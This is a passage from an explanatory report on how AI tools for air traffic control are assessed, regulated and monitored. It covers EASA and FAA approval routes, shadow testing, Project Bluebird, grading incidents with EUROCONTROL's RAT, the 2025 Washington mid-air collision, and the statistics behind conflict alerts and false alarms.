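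The previous version of the concept paper, Issue 2, is a long list of numbered objectives. Under the first, CO-01, the applicant is to identify the "end users that are intended to interact with the AI-based system". For a tool like SMART, the applicant would have to decide early whether controllers count as end users.

*Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM*, from the European research project SafeOPS, shows how a team works through these objectives. The team defines the tool's tasks, describes how people will use it, breaks it down into functions and decides its level, all before starting the safety assessment.

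EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from a failure. It also suggests that authorities ask whether that role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". For the heading tool, the centre would have to show that a busy controller has time to check a suggestion as well as a button to reject it.

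This idea is harder to apply at Level 3. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 3 describes two substitutes for constant human attention. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in a person's place. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. But an independent system seems to meet this requirement only if a person can oversee that system too, and if it misses a fault, the person may never learn of it.

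EASA separates two kinds of explanation. One is the technical detail that engineers and accident investigators need about how the model reached its output. The other is what controllers need and can use within seconds, such as which two aircraft are in conflict and how far apart the suggested turn would leave them.

The data requirements replace some of the lost traceability. Developers have to show how they selected and labelled the data and that it represents the operation. They also declare an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which they have shown that the system works. An engineer still can't trace an output to a rule, but can check whether the tool was working within its declared limits. This is useful when Maastricht redraws its airspace, because the new structure clearly falls outside a domain based on the old one. It is less useful for unusual combinations of conditions.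 Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and the training data may include every setting many times but lack some of the combinations.

After launch, EASA wants to know how the organisation detects "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour". Statistical tests for drift need a baseline, so the centre has to record the model's normal accuracy before anyone relies on it. Controllers can also get worse at the task, and Waller includes the "risk of de-skilling" among EASA's ethics objectives. A centre could check for this by having controllers resolve conflicts without the tool and comparing the results with their earlier performance.

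### The AI Act and the unfinished rules

The EU's AI Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. But Article 2(2) exempts products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include part of aviation law, from nearly all of the Act. The main provisions that still apply are the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and a set of amendments to other laws.

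One of those amendments, Article 108, changes the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. It requires the Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components, including those used in air traffic management. This duty falls on the Commission, and control centres will have to comply with the rules it makes.

A controller's heading tool doesn't seem to be high-risk under either of the AI Act's lists. The Annex I entry for Regulation 2018/1139 concerns the design and production of drones, not controllers' software, and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, mentions road traffic but not air traffic. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems should therefore apply to the tool only through the aviation rules that Article 108 calls for.

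Changes to the AI Act have made its reach harder to follow. The high-risk provisions were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, according to the European Commission. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). None of these dates sets a deadline for EASA's air traffic rules. The amendments also change the definition of "safety component", the term Article 108 depends on, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

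EASA has split the work into two proposals. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first, NPA 2025-07, covers only Level 1 and 2 systems whose models learn from a fixed set of examples, labelled or not. A conflict-solving tool trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered until a later extension. The second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the first's general specifications to each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists Regulations 2017/373 and 2023/1768 and the controller licensing rules among the laws to amend.

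AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its replies or the second proposal. Until EASA finishes, a European centre that installs the heading tool must satisfy the general change and equipment rules, and can use the AI texts as a guide to what its regulator may ask.

### The American route

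The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the service, has a similar process for changes. Staff describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk of each one, assess whether it is acceptable, and treat it if it isn't. A panel with operational and technical knowledge rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Those ratings place it in a high, medium or low risk category, and the FAA cannot introduce a change if a high risk remains. The panel also plans how to monitor the hazards afterwards.

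Rare events make these ratings difficult too. Panel members can use years of maintenance records to estimate how often a radar feed fails. They have no such history for a new learned model, so they rely heavily on test results and judgement to rate the likelihood of failure.

The US differs from Europe mainly in who checks the result. EU law requires the supervisory authority to be independent of the ANSP, at least in its functions. In the US, managers inside the Air Traffic Organization accept most risks themselves. The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, a separate FAA arm that oversees the organisation, must approve certain matters, including changes to separation minimums and the measures for controlling hazards first rated high. A planning tool might involve neither. If a panel decides that the worst credible result of a bad reroute is delay or extra workload, it may rate the hazard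 too low to need the oversight service's approval.

The single agency's inspectors work close to the operation, can get data without going to a separate organization, and may know more about air traffic control than a small national regulator does. But the inspectors and the operation answer to the same administrator. In SMART's case, an inspector who wanted another three months of tests would have had to slow down a project whose launch the administrator was promoting to the press. Europe's separation of the two makes such an objection easier to raise, though it does little good if the regulator chooses not to review the change or has nobody who understands machine learning.

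The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risks are lower. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. This matters for any approval because test results for a learned model still apply until someone retrains it, while a learning model may change enough in service that its earlier results no longer apply.

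The roadmap is a plan rather than a standard with pass criteria, but work on such a standard has continued elsewhere with FAA involvement. At an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented guidelines for developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning, and at that time they hoped to publish them in June 2026. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was also in the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon. American and European requirements for the model itself may therefore end up fairly similar, even if the oversight around them still differs.

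### Simulation and shadow running

Providers can test a tool on simulated traffic at little risk. In fast-time simulation, a computer runs thousands of scenarios without people, which helps find rare combinations of weather and traffic that break the tool. In real-time simulation, controllers sit at working positions and handle simulated aircraft. This shows whether they have time to read a suggestion and what they do when it is wrong. The usefulness of both methods depends on how realistic the simulator is. If simulated pilots always respond within five seconds, the tool may learn to leave too little time for real pilots to respond.

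Shadow running removes that doubt about the traffic. The provider operates the tool on live data while nobody acts on its output. This works well for a forecast because staff can compare the predicted number of aircraft in a sector with the number that arrived. But if the tool predicts 19 aircraft and only 14 arrive, it may have been wrong, or a flow manager may have seen the problem coming and held five on the ground.

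The heading tool is much harder to judge this way. Suppose it suggests turning one aircraft right by 20 degrees, but the controller climbs the other aircraft instead. That resolves the conflict, but nobody finds out whether the turn would have worked. The provider can count how often the tool agrees with controllers, but a suggestion that differs from the controller's choice may also be safe. To test the suggested turn, engineers have to replay the situation in a simulator, which again raises the question of how realistic the simulation is.

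Shadow running can also miss dangerous suggestions if they are rare. If experts check 3,000 independent suggestions and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a centre that receives 200 suggestions a day would get a dangerous one about every five days. Shadow running can't show whether controllers would catch a dangerous suggestion, because nobody acts on the output.

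Proposed Issue 3 formally includes this kind of testing. mefby says it would let developers use "shadow operations" to collect real-world data as evidence of service experience. A sensible next step is limited live use, such as in one sector during light traffic with extra staff, because only live use shows how people behave when the tool's suggestions affect real traffic.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird, which NATS runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has taken the testing of AI controllers unusually far. It began in 2021 and is developing AI agents, software that chooses the instructions a controller would give, which is a much broader task than suggesting one heading. The agents could control a section of UK airspace, and one goal is to run shadow trials on live traffic.

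The researchers first needed a realistic place to test it, so they built a digital twin, a simulation of the en-route airspace that controllers at Swanwick manage, using recorded and live operational data. Ordinary simulators often make a given aircraft type descend in much the same way every time. Because real crews and aircraft differ, the twin uses a learned model to produce a range of plausible flight paths. In 2025 the team reported that its model of descending aircraft predicted descent times with a much smaller average error than a standard performance model. That result concerns the simulator, not the agents, but the value of testing an agent depends on how realistically the simulated aircraft behave.

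In a 2026 paper, the team gave a structured argument, supported by measurements, that the twin is accurate enough for this purpose. Regulation 2017/373 requires the same kind of argument for an operational change, but here the team applied it to the test equipment.

The agents then take a version of the exams that human trainees take. A second 2026 paper describes an assessment based on the UK regulator-approved simulator course that NATS uses to train controllers. Expert instructors watch the agent handle traffic and judge it against the standards they apply to people. This assessment is better than counting conflicts alone, the usual measure in academic studies, because an instructor would fail an agent that kept every aircraft 5 miles apart by giving more instructions than any real crew or colleague could keep up with.

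A human exam is less informative when the candidate is a machine, though. Instructors can pass a trainee after a limited number of exercises because they can assume a lot about people, for example that someone who handles a busy sector competently will also understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cockpit in unusual words. A pass is much weaker evidence about software, which may fail in a situation that looks trivial to a person. But researchers can give an agent the same exercise thousands of times with different winds and slower pilots, which they can't do with a trainee. The exam and the mass testing each cover some of the other's gaps.

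The team is also trying to make an agent whose decisions people can understand. A third 2026 paper describes Mallard, which chooses from a library of strategies that experts helped to write. Before committing to a manoeuvre, Mallard tests it in simulations with different winds, delayed responses and lost communications. Controllers who reviewed its decisions found the reasoning similar to their own, and it resolved conflicts in early tests. Those tests used simplified scenarios, so they give little evidence of how Mallard would perform over London on a summer afternoon with thunderstorms.

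After passing the course, human trainees handle live traffic beside an instructor who can take over at any moment. Before an agent that passed could do the same, NATS would need a safety argument under the UK's version of Regulation 2017/373. The instructor's job would also be harder, because a trainee who is losing control of a sector usually shows it in their voice or by falling behind, while software may give a bad instruction as promptly and clearly as a good one.

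## Finding, grading and acting on safety incidents

Tests before launch cannot reveal every fault in a tool, so an ANSP also has to learn from incidents after launch. People have to notice and record each incident, judge how serious it was, and have the power to make changes. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Controllers had repeatedly warned of the danger and several databases contained signs of it, but the FAA did not act on them.

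### How an incident gets on record

Pilots and controllers must report certain events, including losses of separation. EU law gives them 72 hours to do so, and in the US air traffic staff file a "mandatory occurrence report". These reports cover events on the regulator's list that somebody notices, so they can miss a close pass that breaks no rule. Under visual separation, for example, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for staying clear of it, and the usual radar minimum no longer applies. The two aircraft can then pass 300 feet apart without it counting as a loss of separation.

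Voluntary, confidential reports fill part of that gap. American controllers have the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and anyone in aviation can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people don't have to report to their own regulator. A controller might write that a new tool keeps suggesting turns towards a military area and that colleagues have stopped reading its suggestions, neither of which would show up in radar data. But because people choose whether to report, the number of reports is a poor measure of how many faults a tool has. Ten reports may describe ten different faults or the same one.

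Software can also search radar tracks for aircraft that came too close. The FAA's system for this, Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment, doesn't rely on anyone remembering an incident or being willing to report it. But a track shows only where an aircraft went, not why, or whether the pilots could see each other. If an AI tool suggests a dangerous turn and the controller rejects it, the tracks look normal. The centre won't learn about the dangerous suggestion unless the controller writes a report or the tool keeps a log.

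The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent agency that investigates American aviation accidents. Its final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes five US reporting programmes and three sources of aircraft position data, so the FAA had ways to find safety incidents.

People report less when a report can get them or a colleague into trouble. EU law therefore protects staff who report honest mistakes, but not in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. When controllers use AI advice, managers could also blame them for accepting bad advice without checking it or for rejecting good advice. The alleged reprisals over SMART, if they happened, would also discourage reporting.

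Suppose radar software finds 40 losses of separation at a centre in one year, and controllers report 28 of them. The next year the centre introduces a heading tool, and managers treat every bad suggestion that a controller accepts as the controller's error. The software now finds 50 losses of separation, and controllers report 25. Losses of separation rose by 25% but reports fell by 11%, so anyone who looked only at the reports might credit the tool with an improvement. A centre that has both counts can also see a warning in the reporting rate, which dropped from 70% to 50%.

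Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check a report or find out what happened to it. It still seems worthwhile, because the usual alternative is no report.

### Scoring a loss of separation

European providers grade losses of separation with EUROCONTROL's Risk Analysis Tool (RAT), which adds up points for how close the aircraft came to colliding and how much control pilots and controllers had over the situation. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2014/035/R* (2014) sets out the points, and EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) explains how to choose between them.

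Suppose one aircraft is climbing through another's level, in airspace where the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The heading tool suggests turning the climbing aircraft right by 10 degrees. The controller accepts the suggestion, but the turn is too small. At their closest, the aircraft are 3.1 nautical miles apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The conflict alert sounds, the controller turns the other aircraft as well, and the two regain the required separation before their onboard systems need to intervene.

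The aircraft kept 62% of the horizontal minimum and 40% of the vertical one. RAT uses the better figure, because either distance alone would have been enough to keep them apart, and 62% scores 3 points. RAT uses the worse figure for how fast they were closing when they lost separation. Their horizontal closing speed of 300 knots scores 4 and their vertical one of 1,500 feet a minute scores 2, so the incident gets 4 points for closing speed.

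The remaining points concern control. The controller knew about the conflict in good time, which scores 0. The plan was inadequate, which scores 3. EUROCONTROL advises that carrying out an inadequate plan should normally be scored as inadequate too, which adds another 3. The right-hand column below shows how the same close pass would score if the tool had suggested nothing and the controller had noticed the conflict only after separation was lost.

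| Criterion | Controller accepts a bad turn | Controller misses the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 3 |
| Closing speed | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | 0 | 5 |
| Plan | 3 | 5 |
| Execution | 3 | 5 |
| Conflict alert worked | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Onboard collision avoidance | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots' response to it | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **22** |
| **Class** | **C, significant** | **B, major** |

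In EASA's 2014 table, a total score of 0 to 9 means no safety effect (class E), 10 to 17 means a significant incident (C), 18 to 30 means a major incident (B), and "higher than 31" means a serious incident (A). If the table is read literally, a score of exactly 31 has no class. EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2015/028/R* (2015) defines a serious incident as one in which an accident nearly occurred.

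The distances are the same in both versions of the incident, but the grades differ because avoiding a collision depended more on luck in the second. Recovery can add up to 25 points, while distance and closing speed together can add only 15. RAT can therefore grade a fairly wide miss that nobody controlled as more severe than a closer one that a controller was handling well.

These grades involve judgement. EASA told investigators in a 2015 amendment to adapt the default scores to the circumstances, and a single point can move an incident from significant to major. For a conflict that a controller noticed late but before losing separation, EUROCONTROL suggests 1 point if the controller spotted it unaided, 2 after a prompt from a colleague, a pilot or a system, and 3 if a different controller had to step in. EUROCONTROL also recommends that a panel review the results, and the software lets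 investigators hide the running total so that it doesn't influence their next answer.

RAT also measures how much information is missing. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 100. If the centre can't establish when the controller noticed the conflict, what the plan was or how well the controller carried it out, the total falls by 25. If the closing speed is also missing, the total falls to 65. An incident with a total below 70 goes into class D, "not determined", regardless of its score.

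A separate part of RAT estimates how likely the incident is to happen again. It considers whether the procedures, equipment or staffing were at fault and whether the situation was routine. This estimate is especially important for a learned model because, while a tired controller may never repeat a slip, a fixed model will give the same bad advice whenever it receives the same inputs, at every centre that uses it. A class C incident caused by the model may therefore need action sooner than a class B incident caused by a controller's slip.

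### Recording the software's part

EASA's guidance grades the controller and the supporting system as a single unit on how they handled a conflict, so the 3 points for an inadequate plan don't show whether the plan came from software. That is reasonable for judging severity, because the danger to passengers is the same whether the controller or the software proposed the turn. But the centre also needs to know what the tool did so that it can decide whether to retrain the controller, retrain the model or change the display.

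An incident report would need several extra fields. The entries here are for the bad turn.

| Field | Example entry | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heading tool 4.1 | To find other centres with the same fault |
| Input data | Copy of the radar, wind and flight plan data at 14:06:10 | To run the model again on the same situation |
| Advice shown | Turn right 10 degrees; predicted spacing 6.4 miles | To compare the prediction with the actual 3.1 miles |
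| Response | Accepted unchanged | To establish where the plan came from |
| Times | Shown 14:06:10; accepted 14:06:13 | To judge whether the controller could have checked it |
| Operational domain | Inside the declared limits | To see whether the earlier tests should have covered this case |

The system should record all of this automatically. A controller who has just lost separation won't reliably remember whether a suggestion appeared three or ten seconds before the decision, and has more urgent work than copying down a version number. However, managers can also use the log to see how quickly each controller accepts advice, so the protections for voluntary reports should cover it too. Otherwise controllers may start waiting a few seconds before accepting advice, just to look careful.

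The tool's involvement in an incident doesn't prove that it contributed. If controllers use its advice for 80% of conflicts and the centre has six losses of separation in a year, about five of them will involve the tool even if it is harmless. The centre therefore needs the same data for the thousands of conflicts that ended well, to compare how often separation is lost with and without the tool. This comparison can still mislead, because controllers may use the tool mostly in difficult situations, or mostly in easy ones.

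EUROCONTROL's guidance distinguishes a direct cause, without which the incident would not have happened, from contributing and aggravating factors. A centre could also ask whether the incident would have happened without the software's advice. Engineers can replay the stored data to see whether a different model would have suggested a safe turn, but they can't find out whether the controller, unaided, would have chosen a worse turn than the one the software suggested.

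SMART's part in an incident would be harder to trace. Suppose it helps to send three extra flights into a sector, and two hours later the controller there, with too many aircraft to watch, misses a conflict between two other aircraft. The controller reports that the sector was busy. Unless each rerouted flight carries a tag that stays in the record, the investigator has no reason to look at a recommendation that somebody in Washington approved before the controller's shift began.

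### How much an uneventful period can prove

When the FAA expanded SMART nationwide, it had reported 180 reroutes. Suppose none of them led to an incident. If each reroute has a probability *p* of causing one, and the reroutes are independent, the chance that *n* reroutes cause no incidents is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before this chance falls below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

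For 180 reroutes, 3/*n* is 1.7%, or one incident in 60 reroutes. Nobody would knowingly accept a planning tool that caused incidents that often, but 180 uneventful reroutes can't rule out that rate. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the FAA would need 3 million uneventful reroutes, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day.

Accidents are rarer still. A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that an authority will tolerate from one source of risk, usually stated per flight hour. If the target were five accidents per billion flight hours, an ANSP would need about 600 million flight hours without an accident to show by counting accidents alone that a tool meets it. Maastricht would take about 650 years to accumulate those hours at its 2025 traffic level, assuming each flight spends half an hour in its airspace.

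Even these figures favor the tool, because they assume that each trial is independent. If the 180 reroutes happened on 12 stormy days, and each day's flights all depended on the same weather forecast, the evidence is closer to 12 trials than 180. With 12 trials, the upper limit is about 22%. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident and traced it to the tool, and that the tool stayed the same throughout.

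ANSPs therefore look at precursors, events that resemble the early part of an accident but end harmlessly. The most useful precursor for collisions is the close approach, in which two aircraft pass within a chosen distance of each other. If a centre averages 390 close approaches a month, chance will usually move the monthly count by no more than about 40 either way, so a lasting 25% rise should be visible within a month or two.

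EUROCONTROL's *Composite Risk Index Methodology* combines several kinds of precursor, including losses of separation, runway incursions, unauthorised entries into airspace and technical failures. It gives each reported event a severity from RAT and a probability from historical data, then adjusts the result for flight hours. Because the index is based on reports, it can rise when people report more honestly, or fall when they become afraid to report.

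Precursors are useful for judging accident risk only if they have roughly the same causes as accidents and lead to them at a roughly constant rate. A new tool can change that rate. Suppose spacing software cuts small infringements of the separation minimum on final approach from 100 a year to 20 but occasionally puts two aircraft dangerously close when its wind data fail. The risk of an accident may have risen even though there are fewer infringements. An overseer should therefore consider the severity of the worst events as well as the total number of events, and treat any type of event that the old system never produced as important even if it happens only once.

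### The Washington collision

The airliner in the Washington collision was PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. The helicopter was an Army Black Hawk with a crew of three, on a training evaluation with night vision goggles. They collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

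The accident shows how an organisation can collect the right data and still not act on them, although it did not involve a machine-learned tool.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac that ran close to the approach to runway 33. One controller was handling helicopters as well as the airport's arrivals and departures, jobs that the tower could split between two people. The airliner and the helicopter used different radio frequencies, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew.

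Flight 5342 was heading for runway 1. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead, to leave more space between arrivals on runway 1 so that other aircraft could take off. The captain told his first officer he didn't really want to, but they had checked that the jet could land there and accepted. The change put them on a path towards the helicopter route.

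About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet near the Wilson Bridge was circling to runway 33. The word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's recording. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had not positively identified the jet.

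The controller's conflict alert began 26 seconds before impact. Six seconds later, with the alert audible, the controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved it when the two aircraft were 0.84 miles apart.

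Nobody on the airliner appears to have seen the helicopter until about a second before the collision. The jet's onboard system announced "Traffic, traffic" but gave no instruction, because it suppresses instructions near the ground. The helicopter was at about 278 feet, above the maximum height for the route, and the NTSB found that the Army had not made its pilots adequately aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Each of these failures reduced the passengers' protection, but the safety of the arrangement had depended from the start on a pilot identifying the right set of lights at night.

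There was plenty of evidence that this was dangerous. In an urgent report in March 2025, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter near the airport were less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

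The same period had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings and no such collision. By the 3/*n* rule, that record excludes only rates above about one in 315,000, which at this airport would mean nearly one collision a year. The 85 very close passes were a much clearer warning than the collision record, which was compatible with a risk that nobody would have accepted.

The FAA had warnings besides the 15,214 events, so hindsight is a weaker excuse for missing the danger. Air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns, and the NTSB found that the FAA failed to act on recommendations and did not carry out the regular reviews of the helicopter route that its own rules required. The event data alone would have been harder to interpret at the time, because most of the events were probably routine for an airport with a helicopter route beside it, and an analyst in 2023 would have had alarming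 figures from other airports too.

The Army had its own evidence, including that flights regularly exceeded the route's maximum height, but it had not yet fully put its safety management system in place for flying operations. None of the FAA, the Army or the airlines shared and analysed data well enough to see the full risk.

In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review routes and data and to act on recommendations. It also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic flowing, the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively, the tower team's degraded performance under high workload, and the Army's failure over altimeter errors. Contributing factors included an "unsustainable airport arrival rate", growing traffic and airline schedules that regularly strained the tower's staff.

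The workload finding concerns supervision as well as the number of controllers. The tower had combined the two jobs during a busy period, and the supervisor had no structured way to assess the risk. The NTSB wants the FAA to limit how long supervisors work without a break, give them tools for assessing risk, and make them record why they combine any position with the one that handles arrivals and departures. Those records would let a reviewer see whether a temporary measure had become routine.

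The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. The final report made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The NTSB sent those 33 to FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford on 17 February 2026. They include checking other helicopter routes, reassessing the airport's arrival rate and making conflict alerts better reflect how serious a developing conflict is. The NTSB also wants newer collision avoidance equipment on aircraft. In its simulations, a modified version of this equipment that could give instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of this collision by more than 90%.

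Several of the NTSB's recommendations concern how safety data is handled, and they address the failure to act more directly than any new sensor would. The NTSB asked for standard measures of how close aircraft come to each other, which would let the FAA compare Washington with other airports, and for prompt notice to everyone involved in a close approach. It also asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how the air traffic organisation manages and shares safety data, and the department to convene an independent panel on the organisation's safety culture.

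### Searching the data with AI

Software can combine scattered records faster than people can. Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026) reported on 19 June that the FAA was already using an AI tool from Palantir to predict problems with take-offs and landings. The work had sped up over the previous five months, after a budget law funded it. The tool runs on Foundry, Palantir's data platform. According to FOD News (2026), it searches airport radar, NTSB records, weather data, drone sightings and live aircraft positions for recurring patterns.

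Under an earlier contract worth up to $18.4 million, the FAA used Palantir's Foundry for aircraft certification and safety monitoring, including the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX. Monitoring one aircraft type is a narrower task than looking for unknown hazards at every major airport.

The FAA has already acted on at least one of the new tool's findings. In April 2026 it banned parallel landings at San Francisco after Foundry flagged a cluster of onboard collision-avoidance alerts. The alerts turned out to involve landing procedures that people had applied incorrectly. FOD News calls this the first publicly confirmed case of its kind. An analyst with a map of the alerts might have found the same cluster, so the case doesn't show that AI was necessary. But in San Francisco, unlike in Washington, someone examined the alerts and the FAA changed the operation before an accident.

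The tool looks for recurring patterns and cannot predict a single event with several causes, according to Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026), which cites Politico. The article says the tool therefore could not have prevented the collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express aircraft hit a fire truck on a runway, killing both pilots. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, welcomed the tool but warned against "over-reliance on AI" and said people would have to stay involved in the analysis, at least for the intermediate term.

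Reviewers are also necessary because a large search will find meaningless patterns. Suppose the software checks all 7,200 combinations of 30 airports, 24 hours of the day and 10 kinds of weather. If it flags any combination whose alert count would occur by chance only once in 1,000 times, it will produce about seven false findings even if every airport is equally safe. Someone who knows the airport can often tell whether a cluster makes sense, and can check whether it continues in the next month's data. The search may also miss a real hazard because the data are incomplete. The Black Hawk in Washington, for instance, was not broadcasting its position because someone had set up its transponder incorrectly, although radar still tracked it.

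It is unclear who at the FAA reviews Foundry's findings and who must respond to them. Politico's source was a senior official in the aviation safety management office, so analysts there may see the findings first. But analysts can't close a helicopter route, and the managers who can may also be responsible for keeping traffic moving. The FAA could reduce that conflict by assigning every credible finding to a named person with a deadline, and by recording the reason whenever that person decides to do nothing. The inspector general could then examine the rejected findings as well as those the FAA acted on.

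The same software could in principle check SMART by looking for sectors where losses of separation or overloads become more common after reroutes, but only if the FAA also gave it a record of which flights SMART had moved.

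## Conflict alerts, false alarms and alert fatigue

A conflict alert is the last automatic check on the ground, and it helps only if the controller notices it and responds. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites 11 NTSB investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers missed an alert or didn't respond to it properly. In the Washington collision, the controller did respond, but the alert came only 26 seconds before impact.

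### From radar track to warning

Short-term conflict alert starts with tracks, which are estimates of each aircraft's position, height and velocity based on successive radar updates. The software projects the paths of two aircraft at a time, usually assuming that each will keep its present speed and direction. EUROCONTROL calls this step linear prediction in its reference design, which also has a separate test for pairs that are moving apart quickly.

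The next step is to find the closest approach. Let *r* be the position of one aircraft relative to the other and *v* its relative velocity. After *t* minutes the relative position is *r* + *vt*, and the distance between the aircraft is smallest when

*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)

The dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. The distance at that moment is *d* = |*r* + *vt*|. If *t* is negative, the closest approach has already happened.

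Suppose one aircraft is 10 nautical miles ahead of the other and 3 miles to its left, so *r* = (10, 3), and the gap ahead is closing at 8 miles a minute, so *v* = (−8, 0). Then *r* · *v* = −80 and *v* · *v* = 64, which gives *t* = 1.25 minutes. By then the relative position is (0, 3), so the aircraft pass 3 miles apart.

The software compares that distance with a threshold. If the threshold is 5 miles and both aircraft are at the same height, this pair qualifies for an alert. The controller has less than 75 seconds to prevent a loss of separation, because the aircraft will be within 5 miles of each other after 45 seconds. If either aircraft is climbing or descending, the software also has to check whether they will be too close in height during the same period.

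One bad radar reading can make an aircraft flying straight appear to turn, so the software normally waits for several updates to confirm a conflict. Waiting for two more updates takes 10 seconds if the radar updates every 5 seconds, and 24 seconds if it updates every 12. The system then marks the two aircraft on the controller's screen. On two systems that Allendoerfer and colleagues describe, the letters "CA" appear in red beside both aircraft and an alarm sounds for the sectors responsible for them.

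Suppose both aircraft in the example are turboprops flying at 240 knots in opposite directions, and one is due to turn 40 degrees away from the other in 12 seconds. They will pass about 5.7 miles apart, ignoring the few seconds the turn takes. The controller knows about the turn, but software that projects straight lines doesn't account for it, so it produces a nuisance alert, which is correct by the software's rules but gives the controller no useful information. However, if the pilot forgets to turn, the same alert could be the first sign of a real conflict.

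The software could avoid this alert by looking less far ahead, but it would then warn later about real conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues list the steps that must fit into the warning time. The controller must notice the alert, read the heights, decide what to do and speak to the pilot. The pilot must then answer and act, and the aircraft must change course. If these steps take 40 seconds and confirmation has used 10 of the 45 available, leaving 35, the controller can still prevent a collision but not a loss of separation.

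Better data can ease this trade-off. SESAR JU's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes a version that receives the height selected by the crew and the aircraft's rate of turn. The software can then account for a climbing aircraft that should level off below another one. It still can't predict a planned turn, because the turn rate changes only once the aircraft starts turning. If the software holds back an alert because the crew has selected a safe height, it will warn later than it otherwise would when an aircraft climbs through that height by mistake.

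### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if real conflicts are rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and the system detects 99% of real conflicts but also gives an alert for 1% of harmless encounters. Among 100,000 encounters, there are 100 real conflicts, and the system warns about 99 of them. It also warns about 999 of the 99,900 harmless encounters. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

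99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Detecting every real conflict would raise the share of alerts that are true only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. For 90% of alerts to be true, the system would have to give false alerts in no more than about one in 9,000 harmless encounters.

A well-chosen alert threshold can still produce mostly false alerts. If a missed conflict is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless interruption, the system should warn whenever the chance of a real conflict is above roughly 1 in 1,000. But this calculation treats each alert separately. If repeated false alerts cause alert fatigue, making controllers slower to respond to real ones, each false alert does more harm than the interruption alone, and the threshold should be higher.

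### Do controllers stop responding?

The FAA asked for the Allendoerfer study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, because the controllers involved seemed not to have noticed the alerts or responded properly. The researchers compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at en-route and approach facilities and in towers. Controllers made no response to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of the approach and tower alerts.

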